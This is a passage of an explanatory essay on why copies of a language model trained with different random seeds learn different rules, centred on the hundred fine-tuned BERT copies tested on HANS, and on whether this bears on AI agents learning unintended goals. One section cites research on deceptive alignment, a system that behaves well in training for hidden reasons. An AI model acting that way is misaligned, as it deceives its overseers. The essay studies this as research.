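# What seed-dependent rules in fine-tuned language models suggest about learned goals

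## The two phenomena and the argument that links them

Language models are programs that learn to handle text from examples, and chance plays a part in the learning. Two copies of a model trained on the same data can get the same test score but give opposite answers to a kind of question that appeared in neither the training data nor the test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, documented this in a hundred copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. Some copies usually recognized that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", and others almost never did.

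Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, see this as a small, measurable version of a larger problem. A system that acts in the world may learn a goal that fits its training but is still wrong. If chance can determine which rule a text classifier learns, it may also determine which goal such a system learns. This inference involves more steps than it first appears to, and explaining them requires some terminology.

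### Training, loss and the random seed

A language model is a neural network, a large calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training adjusts them. The training program feeds the model a small batch of examples, compares the model's outputs with the desired ones, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far off and low when they are close. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch. For a model that sorts texts into classes, the usual loss over *n* examples is

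$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights, *x* for a text, *y* for its correct label, and *p* for the probability that the model gives to that label. A model that puts all its probability on the correct labels has a loss of zero. Nothing in the formula depends on how the model arrived at its probabilities.

Language models usually go through this process in two stages. In pretraining, the longer stage, the model learns to predict words in a huge body of general text. In fine-tuning, it learns from examples of one particular task, such as pairs of sentences labeled according to whether the first implies the second. Because pretraining is expensive, researchers often do it once and then fine-tune many copies of the resulting model.

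Both stages involve random choices, which a computer calculates from a starting number called the random seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of choices. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that the seed affects fine-tuning through the order of the training batches and the initial values of the weights. McCoy and colleagues started every run (one complete training from one seed) with identical pretrained BERT weights, so the seed set only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. In pretraining, the seed sets the initial value of every weight in the model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied the pretraining seed across 278 small models and kept the data, the design of the network and the training method the same.

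A seed carries no information about the task or what the designer wants, so nobody can tell before training whether seed 7 or seed 8 will give the better result.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a library fine-tunes a model to sort incoming messages into requests and everything else. Its training data consist of thousands of messages like these two:

- "Could you renew my card?" (request)
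- "The reading room was cold." (not a request)

Rule A counts a message as a request if the sender wants the library to do something. Rule B counts it as a request if it ends in a question mark. If the requests in the data are exactly the messages that end in a question mark, both rules label every message correctly, and two models that follow them with equal confidence have equal loss. The rules disagree on a new message such as "Please renew my card", which is a request under Rule A but not under Rule B.

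"Rule" here means only a regularity in how a model answers a class of inputs. A model can follow Rule B without containing anything like the thought "look for the question mark". Rule B is a heuristic, a simple rule that works on most training examples but is not the one the designer intended.

More messages from the same mailbox would not reveal the difference. Like standard test sets, they are in-distribution, meaning that they are new to the model but come from the same source as the training data. Messages from a different source, such as a branch library whose users write in curt imperatives, are out-of-distribution. To find out which rule a model follows, a tester can write a diagnostic set, which is a collection of messages on which the two rules disagree, such as polite commands and idle questions.

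Real data are seldom this tidy. Perhaps 20 messages in 10,000 are requests without a question mark. Rule B would then be 0.2 percentage points less accurate, and a model could close even that gap by memorizing the exceptions. So in practice, the rules are mostly nearly tied. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong scores on held-out data, meaning in-distribution examples kept back from training. Those models may behave quite differently on data from outside that distribution.

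Something must still determine which solution a network learns, and the seed is only one candidate. Every learner also has inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. When the colours are swapped, the network could classify the objects by colour or by shape, and according to Hubinger it uses colour every time.

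If the designer wanted shape, that is a shared failure, because all runs make the same error whatever the seed. In the library, a strong bias towards punctuation would lead every run to Rule B. With a weak bias, the rule a run learns might depend on the seed. Some runs would then mishandle "Please renew my card" while others got it right, which is a seed-dependent failure. Someone who trains only one model can't tell the two kinds of failure apart.

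### From text classifiers to agents

The other phenomenon, goal misgeneralization, comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a system called an agent takes actions in an environment, often a video game, and training strengthens the actions that lead to reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that fitted its training and that its designers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the far end. This can happen even when the designers have specified the reward correctly, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in the subtitle of *Goal Misgeneralization*.

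"Reach the far end" is a proxy goal because it earned the same reward as the intended goal during training. An agent that runs into the first obstacle of an unfamiliar level has a capability problem, which Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish from the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. A faulty reward is also a separate problem, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls goal misspecification. Alignment researchers worry more about the competent agent than the incompetent one, because competently pursuing a wrong goal can do far more damage than an accident.

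Several authors have drawn on the resemblance to the library's question marks. Hubinger cites the BERT result in his talk while asking whether training would produce a system that has the intended goal or one that only behaves well in training for reasons of its own. He assumes that the two behave identically during training, so he looks to inductive biases for an answer. He reads the BERT result as evidence for path dependence, which means that a final model's behaviour depends on details of how training went. He also cites evidence against it, and says he leans slightly that way. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a later post he co-wrote, directly addresses whether properties like "deceptiveness" and "goal" vary between runs with different seeds, and takes a "mostly agnostic" position.

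Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to linking the two phenomena. They retrained maze-running agents with new seeds and found that equally capable agents could head for different objects. Their seed also determined which mazes an agent trained on, so the agents did not see exactly the same data, which complicates the comparison with BERT.

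### The argument in five premises

Put together from these works, the argument runs as follows.

1. Runs that differ only in their seed, and that score equally well on in-distribution tests, adopt different rules.
2. So the training signal, that is, the labels and the loss computed from them, does not fix the rule.
3. What does fix the rule is arbitrary with respect to the designer's intention.
4. All this also holds for larger and newer models.
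5. Learned goals stand to reward as learned rules stand to labels.

**Conclusion:** which goal a trained system acquires is partly arbitrary.

The following sections test each premise in turn. The conclusion depends on premise 4 to extend beyond small or old models, and on premise 5 to apply to goals at all.

Premise 2 follows from premise 1, because if the labels and the loss had been enough to determine the rule, all runs would have ended with the same one. But "does not fix" is a modest claim. The library's data exclude many rules, such as the rule that every message is a request, and a few hundred labelled messages like "Please renew my card" would give Rule B a high loss too. Premise 2 therefore concerns a given set of training data, and it does not imply that no data could determine the rule.

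The argument depends on what "arbitrary" means in premise 3. It can mean that the outcome changes with the seed, which is roughly what McCoy and colleagues mean when they call a model's choice among equally good solutions "essentially arbitrary". It can also mean that the outcome, even if predictable, has no connection with what the designer wanted. Hubinger's colour-loving network is arbitrary only in the second sense, since anyone who knows about the bias can predict the result. Ngo and colleagues mean something similar when they write that training selects goals for low loss and for biases that may favour simple goals, "but not necessarily desirable ones".

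Premise 3 could also be false for a particular task. A model trained on a great deal of text may already distinguish requests from other sentences, in which case Rule A could be easier to learn and the inductive bias would favor the rule the designer intended. McCoy and colleagues suggest stronger inductive biases as a way to make runs agree, but whether the runs would agree on the *intended* rule depends on the bias.

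The evidence on premise 4 is mixed. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by present standards. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the word predictions of larger models with different seeds became more similar again late in pretraining, while those of smaller models never did. This seems to count against the premise, though models that agree about the next word in ordinary text may still disagree on an unfamiliar kind of question. An earlier post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, argued that fine-tuning the largest models of the time was probably seed-dependent, because their pretraining stopped far from convergence, the point at which further training changes little. That argument is a speculative inference from smaller models.

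Premise 5 extends the argument from classifiers to agents by analogy. Two goals can earn the same reward, just as two rules can fit the same labels equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different one in new situations. The result establishes that this is possible, but it does not show how often it happens or that two seeds would produce two goals.

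Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds. The coin agent, the standard example, is therefore a failure shared across runs, closer to Hubinger's colour detector than to the hundred copies of BERT. It supports the idea that a learned goal can be unrelated to the designer's intention, but not the idea that the goal varies by chance from one run to the next.

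The word "partly" is essential to the conclusion because reward rules out most goals. An agent that always ran to the left-hand end of the level would have earned nothing in training, so no seed is likely to produce one. The argument leaves open which goal an agent learns among those that would have earned high reward, such as reaching the coin or reaching the far end of the level.

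## One hundred copies of BERT that learned different rules

The main evidence for the first premise is an experiment on one hundred copies of BERT. McCoy and colleagues released the results in 2019 and published them in November 2020 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks. They used the smaller of the two BERT models that Google first released.

Researchers already knew that seeds could matter a great deal in artificial tasks. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 copies of a small network to rewrite strings of symbols. All 50 scored above 99.7% on strings of familiar length, but on longer strings scores ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained 50,000 small networks to apply one lookup table after another,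 and only about 2% of them got more than 80% of the unseen combinations right. In such studies, the experimenters had deliberately kept certain kinds of example out of the training data. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether seeds also matter when the training data is ordinary language that nobody has arranged to be ambiguous.

### The task and its training data

The task is natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. *Entailment* means the premise implies the hypothesis, *contradiction* means the premise rules it out, and *neutral* means the premise does neither. "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", while "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". If the premise is that someone lives in Carrollton and the hypothesis is that they have a house there, the label is neutral,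 because they may or may not have one.

The training examples came from MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). They showed paid online workers sentences from ten kinds of English text, including travel guides, fiction and transcribed phone calls. For each sentence, a worker wrote one new sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The training set contains 392,702 of the resulting pairs, from five of the ten kinds of text. McCoy and colleagues used a smaller development set from the same five kinds as their in-distribution test, because the labels of the official test set are not public.

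In pairs written this way, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is usually entailed by it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched the MNLI training set for such pairs and found 2,158 labeled as entailment and 261 that were not, so a model that always guesses entailment for them is right about 89% of the time. The 261 exceptions make up fewer than 7 in every 10,000 training pairs and are rarer than the unpunctuated requests in the library's mailbox. About half of them are also weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

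By the same counts, only about 0.6% of the training pairs have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise, and no model could do well on MNLI with a rule that covers so few pairs. The experiment concerns only how the hundred copies handle this kind of pair.

### HANS and its three heuristics

To test that corner, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a diagnostic set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three heuristics:

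- **Lexical overlap:** assume that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. This wrongly leads from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** assume that a premise entails any unbroken string of words within it. This wrongly leads from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This wrongly leads from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

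The heuristics are nested because a complete grammatical unit is also an unbroken string, and an unbroken string consists of words from the premise. The designers therefore made sure that examples for a broader heuristic did not also fall under a narrower one.

Each heuristic has ten sentence templates, five for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. The subject-object swap template, for instance, takes a sentence of the form "The *noun* *verb* the *noun*" and exchanges the nouns. HANS contains 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. The designers chose the vocabulary so that a model could not succeed by spotting absurd sentences such as "The book read the student", and they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in the relevant constructions. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction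 and neutral are hard to tell apart for many of these sentences. If a model answers contradiction or neutral, that counts as non-entailment.

Such sentences are stilted, but three linguists who did not know the set got 97% right. Ninety-five online workers managed only 76%, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), so the heuristics probably did not cause their mistakes. The four models that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested were almost always right where the heuristics were right, but mostly scored below 10% where the heuristics were wrong. One of the four, a fine-tuned BERT, scored 0% on subject-object swap. This was a single run, so it could not show whether BERT always ignores the difference between subject and object after fine-tuning on MNLI.

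### One hundred runs with nearly the same test score

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the classifier's initial weights. Each run made three passes through the training set and updated the weights of both BERT and the classifier.

On the MNLI development set, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average, whereas two models that each scored 84% and made their mistakes independently would agree on at most about 73%. Of the 9,815 pairs, 6,526 were labeled correctly by all 100 runs and 526 by none.

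Some of those 526 pairs have doubtful labels. Others require world knowledge, such as what nodding means. A few seem to be cases where the lexical overlap heuristic caused errors on natural text. In one premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows another horse, Gray Cloud. The hypothesis is that he borrowed Whitebelly, and no run labeled the pair a contradiction.

On the remaining 2,763 pairs, 28% of the set, some copies were right and others wrong. The copies therefore differed even on familiar material, though their total scores were nearly the same.

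### Where the runs came apart

HANS divides into six main categories, two for each heuristic. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 runs in each, in percent.

| Heuristic | Its answer is | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | right | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Subsequence | right | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Constituent | right | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
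| Lexical overlap | wrong | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence | wrong | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | wrong | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Results were fairly consistent across runs in five of the six categories. Every run did well in the three where the heuristics give the right answer, and badly in the two where the subsequence and constituent heuristics give the wrong one. Someone who had trained only one of the hundred copies would have found these two failures just as reliably as McCoy and colleagues did.

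The spread is in the sixth category, the pairs that break the lexical overlap heuristic. It has five subcategories, again with accuracy in percent:

| Construction | Example of a false inference | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
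| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Subject-object swap is the most striking case because a reader only needs to know who did what to whom. The earlier BERT's score of 0% was the bottom of a range that reached 66% across the hundred copies.

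On passives, by contrast, no run got more than 4% of the false inferences right, yet all runs scored at least 99% on the true ones, such as the step from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". So every copy answered "entailment" to almost any passive premise whose words reappeared in the hypothesis, whatever the order of the nouns. Even the run that got 66% of the swapped sentences right had learned something narrower about active sentences than a general ability to work out who did what to whom, because it would have used that general ability on passives too.

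Results for the other heuristics also varied in ways the averages don't show. The constituent category includes sentences such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", from which it does not follow that the senators ran. Scores on these ranged from 14% to 70% across runs, but no run exceeded 5% on four other subcategories outside lexical overlap. Whether a failure is shared or seed-dependent seems to depend on the construction, and a tester could not have predicted which it would be from the heuristics alone.

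### How to read the scores

The right answer is "non-entailment" for every pair that breaks a heuristic, so a run's score is the share of these pairs to which it gave that answer. Random guessing would score 50%, and always following the heuristic would score 0%. A score near zero is therefore a sign that the model followed the heuristic consistently, rather than failing to understand the sentences and guessing.

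Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. A run that got half of the lexical overlap pairs right wasn't guessing, because guessing would also have got only about half right where the heuristic gives the correct answer, and no run fell below 93% there. The run did distinguish true inferences from false ones, but not reliably. It could have got the same score by following the heuristic for some verbs and nouns but not others, or by weighing word overlap against word order and coming out close to the dividing line each time.

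"Adopting a heuristic" is therefore a matter of degree in this experiment. The average run gave the heuristic's answer to about four swapped pairs in five, and even the best run gave it to one in three, so none of the hundred followed the intended rule throughout. In the first premise of the argument, "adopt different rules" has to mean "follow a heuristic to very different extents". In the library, each copy would mishandle somewhere between a third and all of the polite commands.

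The spread in scores is too large to be noise, so the runs clearly differ in some systematic way. If every answer to a swapped pair were an independent draw with a 19% chance of being right, scores on 1,000 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. The observed standard deviation is 17 points.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain how differences of this size can arise. Working at the same time as McCoy and colleagues, they trained BERT and several other models ten times each and tested them on a wide range of data sets. They split the variance of a model's accuracy across seeds into two parts:

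$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

Here *N* is the number of test items, and *C* is 1 if the model gets an item right and 0 if not. The first part measures how much the answers to single items change from seed to seed, and the second measures how much the answers to different items change together. For BERT on MNLI the two parts were of similar size, with square roots of 0.18 and 0.16 percentage points. On HANS the square roots were 0.10 and 1.51 points, so nearly all the variance came from items that changed together, mostly ones built from the same template.

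This finding supports the idea that the runs learned rules, since a run that changes its answer to one swapped pair tends to change its answer to the others. But it also means that 1,000 swapped pairs are closer to one question in 1,000 wordings than to 1,000 separate questions, so a fairly small difference between two models could change many answers at once and produce a large difference in score. Zhou and colleagues also found that HANS scores fluctuated considerably during training while MNLI scores stayed smooth, so a run's final score may partly depend on when training stopped. Fluctuation is unlikely to explain all the differences between runs, though, because *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the better and worse of these 100 runs lie in separate basins, or regions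 of weight space.

Zhou and colleagues found a gap of only about four points between the best and worst overall HANS scores. They averaged over all the categories, most of which hardly vary, and they had ten runs per model, while McCoy and colleagues had a hundred. They also found steady MNLI scores and unsteady HANS scores in RoBERTa and XLNet, but both models are of BERT's generation, so it is unclear whether newer ones behave the same way.

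### The proposed explanation and two remedies

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the copies learned different rules because of the shape of the loss. In a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss, training moves downhill until it reaches a local minimum, a point from which every small step leads upward. If many minima are equally low and the network has only a weak preference among them, the initial weights and the order of the examples can decide where a run ends up. McCoy and colleagues call this explanation likely, but it is a conjecture, because they compared the answers of the finished models and did not examine the landscape. They also conjecture that runs would vary even more if each began with its own pretraining, since the vast majority of the initial weights were identical in their experiment.

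They propose two ways to reduce the variation, neither of which they tested on the hundred copies. One is to use models with stronger inductive biases, which would favor some minima over others. An earlier experiment by two of them shows what this might achieve. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained small networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules. One moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My walrus that will eat can giggle", the first rule gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" and the second gives the ungrammatical "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" They trained 100 copies of each of six network designs on each of two versions of the language. Accuracy often varied widely among copies of the same design. But one design strongly preferred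 the correct rule, and a closely related one moved the first auxiliary nearly 100% of the time, so a strong bias can favor either rule.

The other remedy is to use training data that cover more linguistic constructions, so that fewer minima are compatible with ignoring some of them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, none of which appeared in HANS itself, to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

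The added pairs used the same templates as HANS, so the models might have memorized them. The researchers therefore repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT handled some of the missing constructions well and others very badly. When they left out passive premises that entail their hypothesis but kept those that do not, BERT scored 0% on the omitted ones. The extra data had probably replaced one heuristic with another by teaching BERT to answer "non-entailment" to every passive premise, the reverse of the mistake all hundred copies made. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* reports a single score for each model, so the test shows that added examples can raise accuracy on HANS, but not whether they make runs with different seeds behave more alike.

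## What disagreement between seeds proves about the training signal

The hundred copies of BERT varied widely on sentences with swapped subjects and objects but hardly at all on passives, where almost every answer was wrong. The variation on swapped sentences clearly supports the argument's second premise, that the labels and the loss do not determine the rule a model learns. The results on passives may support it too, depending on how underspecification is defined and what a tester can infer when runs agree.

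### Underspecification and structural failure

D'Amour and colleagues apply the term to a pipeline, by which they mean the full procedure that someone follows to train and validate a predictor. The many predictors that an underspecified pipeline can return rarely have exactly equal held-out scores, so in practice the definition needs a small margin ε:

$$\mathcal{F}^*_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

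Here 𝓕 contains every predictor that the network can express, and *R*(*f*) is the error rate of predictor *f* on data from the same source as the training data. The set 𝓕* contains every predictor whose error rate is within ε of the lowest, and the pipeline returns one of them. If we treat the best of the hundred copies as the best predictor, setting ε to 1.2 percentage points puts all hundred in 𝓕*. The set also contains the library's Rule A and Rule B, whose error rates differ by 0.2 points.

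Within such a set, the held-out score poorly predicts behavior elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem within single training runs when they compared snapshots of a model from different points in training. Snapshots that did better on MNLI also did better on other standard test sets, with correlations above 0.95, but MNLI scores correlated only weakly with scores on diagnostic sets.

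D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where people use the model. Suppose the clerk who labeled the library's messages looked only at the last character and filed 300 unpunctuated requests in 10,000 messages as "not a request". Rule A would then contradict 3% of the labels and, with a margin of one point, drop out of the set. Any run that fits the labels well would follow Rule B or something close. Training more copies would not help, and picking the copy with the best held-out score would make matters worse. Under underspecification, by contrast, a model that follows the intended rule would pass the same held-out test, and the difficulty is finding it.

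A seed-dependent failure always indicates underspecification, since some runs avoid the error and score just as well. A shared failure is harder to interpret because it has two possible causes that a tester can't tell apart by comparing seeds. The labels may favor the wrong rule, as the clerk's do, or they may fit both the right and wrong rules while the network's inductive bias leads every run to the same wrong one.

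*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) proposes a stricter definition of underspecification for two-choice tasks. It requires a set of models in which every model has error below a small threshold on both training and validation data, and any two models give different answers on nearly every out-of-distribution input. The degree of underspecification is the size of the largest such set as a share of all possible models. This definition is too strict if taken literally, because at least two of any three models that answer yes or no must agree on each input, so three models cannot all disagree with one another nearly everywhere. The copies of BERT would not qualify either, since they agree about almost all the true inferences in HANS, so the looser definition fits the evidence better.

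### Five pretrainings, twenty fine-tunings each

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction from health records, and medical genomics. For the language experiment, they pretrained BERT-large with five different seeds and fine-tuned each result with 20 seeds, producing 100 models. They compared the models' accuracy on MNLI and HANS and tested whether the models used gender as a shortcut. They conclude from their results across these fields that predictors with equivalent held-out scores can behave very differently in use.

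The design varies the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed, whereas the hundred copies all shared one pretraining. Comparing pairs of models that differ only in fine-tuning seed with pairs that differ in both seeds can show how much the pretraining seed adds to the disagreement. But there are only five pretrainings, and extra fine-tuning runs do not make up for that.

Zhou and colleagues report results from fine-tuning both sizes of BERT with ten seeds each. They divided the standard deviation on each test set by the one on MNLI and adjusted for the sizes of the sets, so a value of 1 means the same instability as on MNLI. On HANS, the value rose from 11 for the smaller BERT to 18 for BERT-large, but fell from 15 for the smaller RoBERTa to 10 for RoBERTa-large, so size had no consistent effect on that set. The highest value in their comparison was 27, for RoBERTa-large on a set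 of problems about numbers.

### How often two runs disagree

Suppose a share *p* of all runs answers a two-choice item correctly. Two runs picked at random disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or if the first is wrong and the second right, which is equally likely. The probability of disagreement is therefore

$$D = 2p(1-p)$$

It is zero when all runs give the same answer and reaches its maximum of one half when they split evenly. For a whole category of items, some of which are harder than others, the average is

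$$\bar{D} = 2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

where *p̄* is the mean accuracy and the variance measures how much *p* differs from item to item. Since a variance can't be negative, the mean accuracy alone gives an upper limit. For the false subject-object swaps, with a mean of 0.19, two copies of BERT disagreed on at most about 0.31 of the pairs. For the false passives, with a mean of 0.01, the limit is about 0.02.

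To show that the copies disagreed more about the swaps than about the passives, we need a lower limit for the swaps as well as the two upper limits. The spread in scores provides one, because two copies whose scores differ by ten points must give different answers to at least 10% of the items. With a standard deviation of 0.17, the squared difference between two random copies' scores averages about 0.058. No two scores differed by more than 0.66, so the average difference was at least 0.058/0.66, or about 0.09. Two random copies therefore disagreed, on average, on between 9% and 31% of the swapped pairs, but on no more than about 2% of the passives.

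But the copies did far worse on the passives. The formula gives the same result for *p* = 0.01 as for *p* = 0.99, so low disagreement doesn't show that the copies learned a correct rule. The copies agreed more closely about false passives than about ordinary MNLI pairs, on which two copies gave different labels 6.9% of the time. However, MNLI has three labels and HANS only two, so there are more ways to disagree on MNLI.

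This matters because it is tempting to use disagreement as a substitute for accuracy, since anyone can measure it without knowing the right answers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. The hundred copies share their pretraining, so they are not fully independent, and they depart from this pattern even on familiar material, where they were wrong about 16% of the time. On the false passives they were wrong 99% of the time, but a tester who estimated their error from their disagreement would have put it at 2%.

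An older network called ESIM is a similar case. Zhou and colleagues measured its instability on HANS at 0.8, slightly less than on MNLI. But McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that ESIM scored near zero on the pairs that break each of the three heuristics, so it was probably steady because it was nearly always wrong. When Zhou and colleagues tested ESIM with pretrained word representations, its instability on HANS rose to 4.6. Perhaps runs vary more once models begin to depart from a heuristic, because each run can do so by a different amount. If so, disagreement between runs could rise as models improve.

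### Three claims about what determines the rule

Premise 2 is about the training signal, but seed experiments invite three different claims:

1. The data do not determine the rule.
2. The data and the learner's inductive bias together do not determine the rule.
3. The whole procedure, including its seed, does determine the rule.

The variation between seeds is direct evidence that the data and the bias together did not determine the rule. The hundred copies had the same data, network, pretrained weights and training method, and therefore the same bias, but their accuracy on swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. So the data alone did not determine the rule either.

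In this argument, "inductive bias" means only what all the runs have in common. Teney and colleagues define inductive biases more broadly, as the properties of a learning algorithm that determine which model it returns. If those properties include the order of the examples, then data and bias determine the rule by definition, whereas under the narrower meaning experiments can test whether they do.

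The support is also limited to the inputs on which runs vary. For passives, the data and the bias together were enough to produce nearly the same answers every time. Even for swapped sentences they restricted the results, since no copy got more than two-thirds of the false inferences right, and the seed determined only where a copy fell within that limit.

The claim that the whole procedure determines the rule needs separate evidence that repeating a run with the same seed produces the same model. It will if the computer repeats every calculation exactly, but even a tiny deviation can change the result. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit in a network's starting weights produced as much variation in its predictions as a new run. Jordan replicated this, though the effect depended on how long training lasted. So it would be a mistake to say that seed 7 favors Rule A, because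 it might lead to Rule B on a machine that rounds numbers slightly differently.

### Ambiguity that seeds do not reveal

Equally good runs that follow different rules are sufficient evidence that the training signal is underspecified. Runs can also agree when the signal is underspecified, because a bias can settle an ambiguity the same way every time, as it did for the network design that moved the first auxiliary in nearly all its runs.

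The passives seem to be another such case. After McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and its MNLI score rose by 0.3 points. The network can therefore express a predictor that handles passives and does about as well on MNLI as the hundred copies. That predictor belongs to 𝓕*, although a hundred ordinary fine-tuning runs on MNLI did not find it. The argument only requires that the MNLI score did not fall by much, so it holds even if the gain, which comes from a single run, was luck. MNLI did not noticeably penalize the right answer on passives, so the shared failure there is unlike the library clerk's labels.

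McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen reach a similar view with a different argument. Pretrained BERT does well at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a verb's subject from its object. They think it unlikely that fine-tuning on the much smaller MNLI removed this ability, and more likely that MNLI did not make clear how information about subjects and objects applies to inference.

They also compared different kinds of network trained on the same data. SPINN, which receives the grammatical structure of each sentence along with its words, did markedly better than ESIM on the pairs that break the subsequence and constituent heuristics. They infer that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, and that SPINN's bias lets it use that evidence. Someone who trained only ESIM, with any number of seeds, might have concluded that the data contained no such evidence.

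Teney and colleagues search for hidden alternatives more directly, by training models to differ. They train several image classifiers together on the same data and add two penalties to the usual loss. The first is the squared cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients, which list how much a model's output would change if each input value changed slightly. This penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular, so that the models respond to different features of the image. With this penalty alone, the models could differ only in how they react to changes in isolated pixels that never occur in photographs. The second penalty therefore keeps each model's gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary.

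In one experiment, three models that answered questions about pictures gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different visual clues. The method uncovered some features that ordinary training had missed. Teney and colleagues note that different initial weights do not always produce significantly different models, so they need the penalties.

A rule that appears only under such pressure is consistent with the data, but ordinary training may never produce it. The method therefore provides evidence that the data do not determine the rule, but little evidence of how often an ordinary run would adopt a different one. Seed experiments reveal only the rules that ordinary training produces, and with few runs they can miss some of those. In the lookup-table experiment by Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, about 2% of the networks generalized well, so a researcher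 who trained only ten would have had about an 82% chance of seeing none that did.

### Could the differences be noise?

All of this assumes that the runs really differ, and Jordan's analysis raises the possibility that they don't. A test set is a finite sample, so one run can beat another by luck and lose the advantage on fresh data. If the HANS scores varied for that reason, premise 1 would be false and seed variation would provide no evidence about the training signal.

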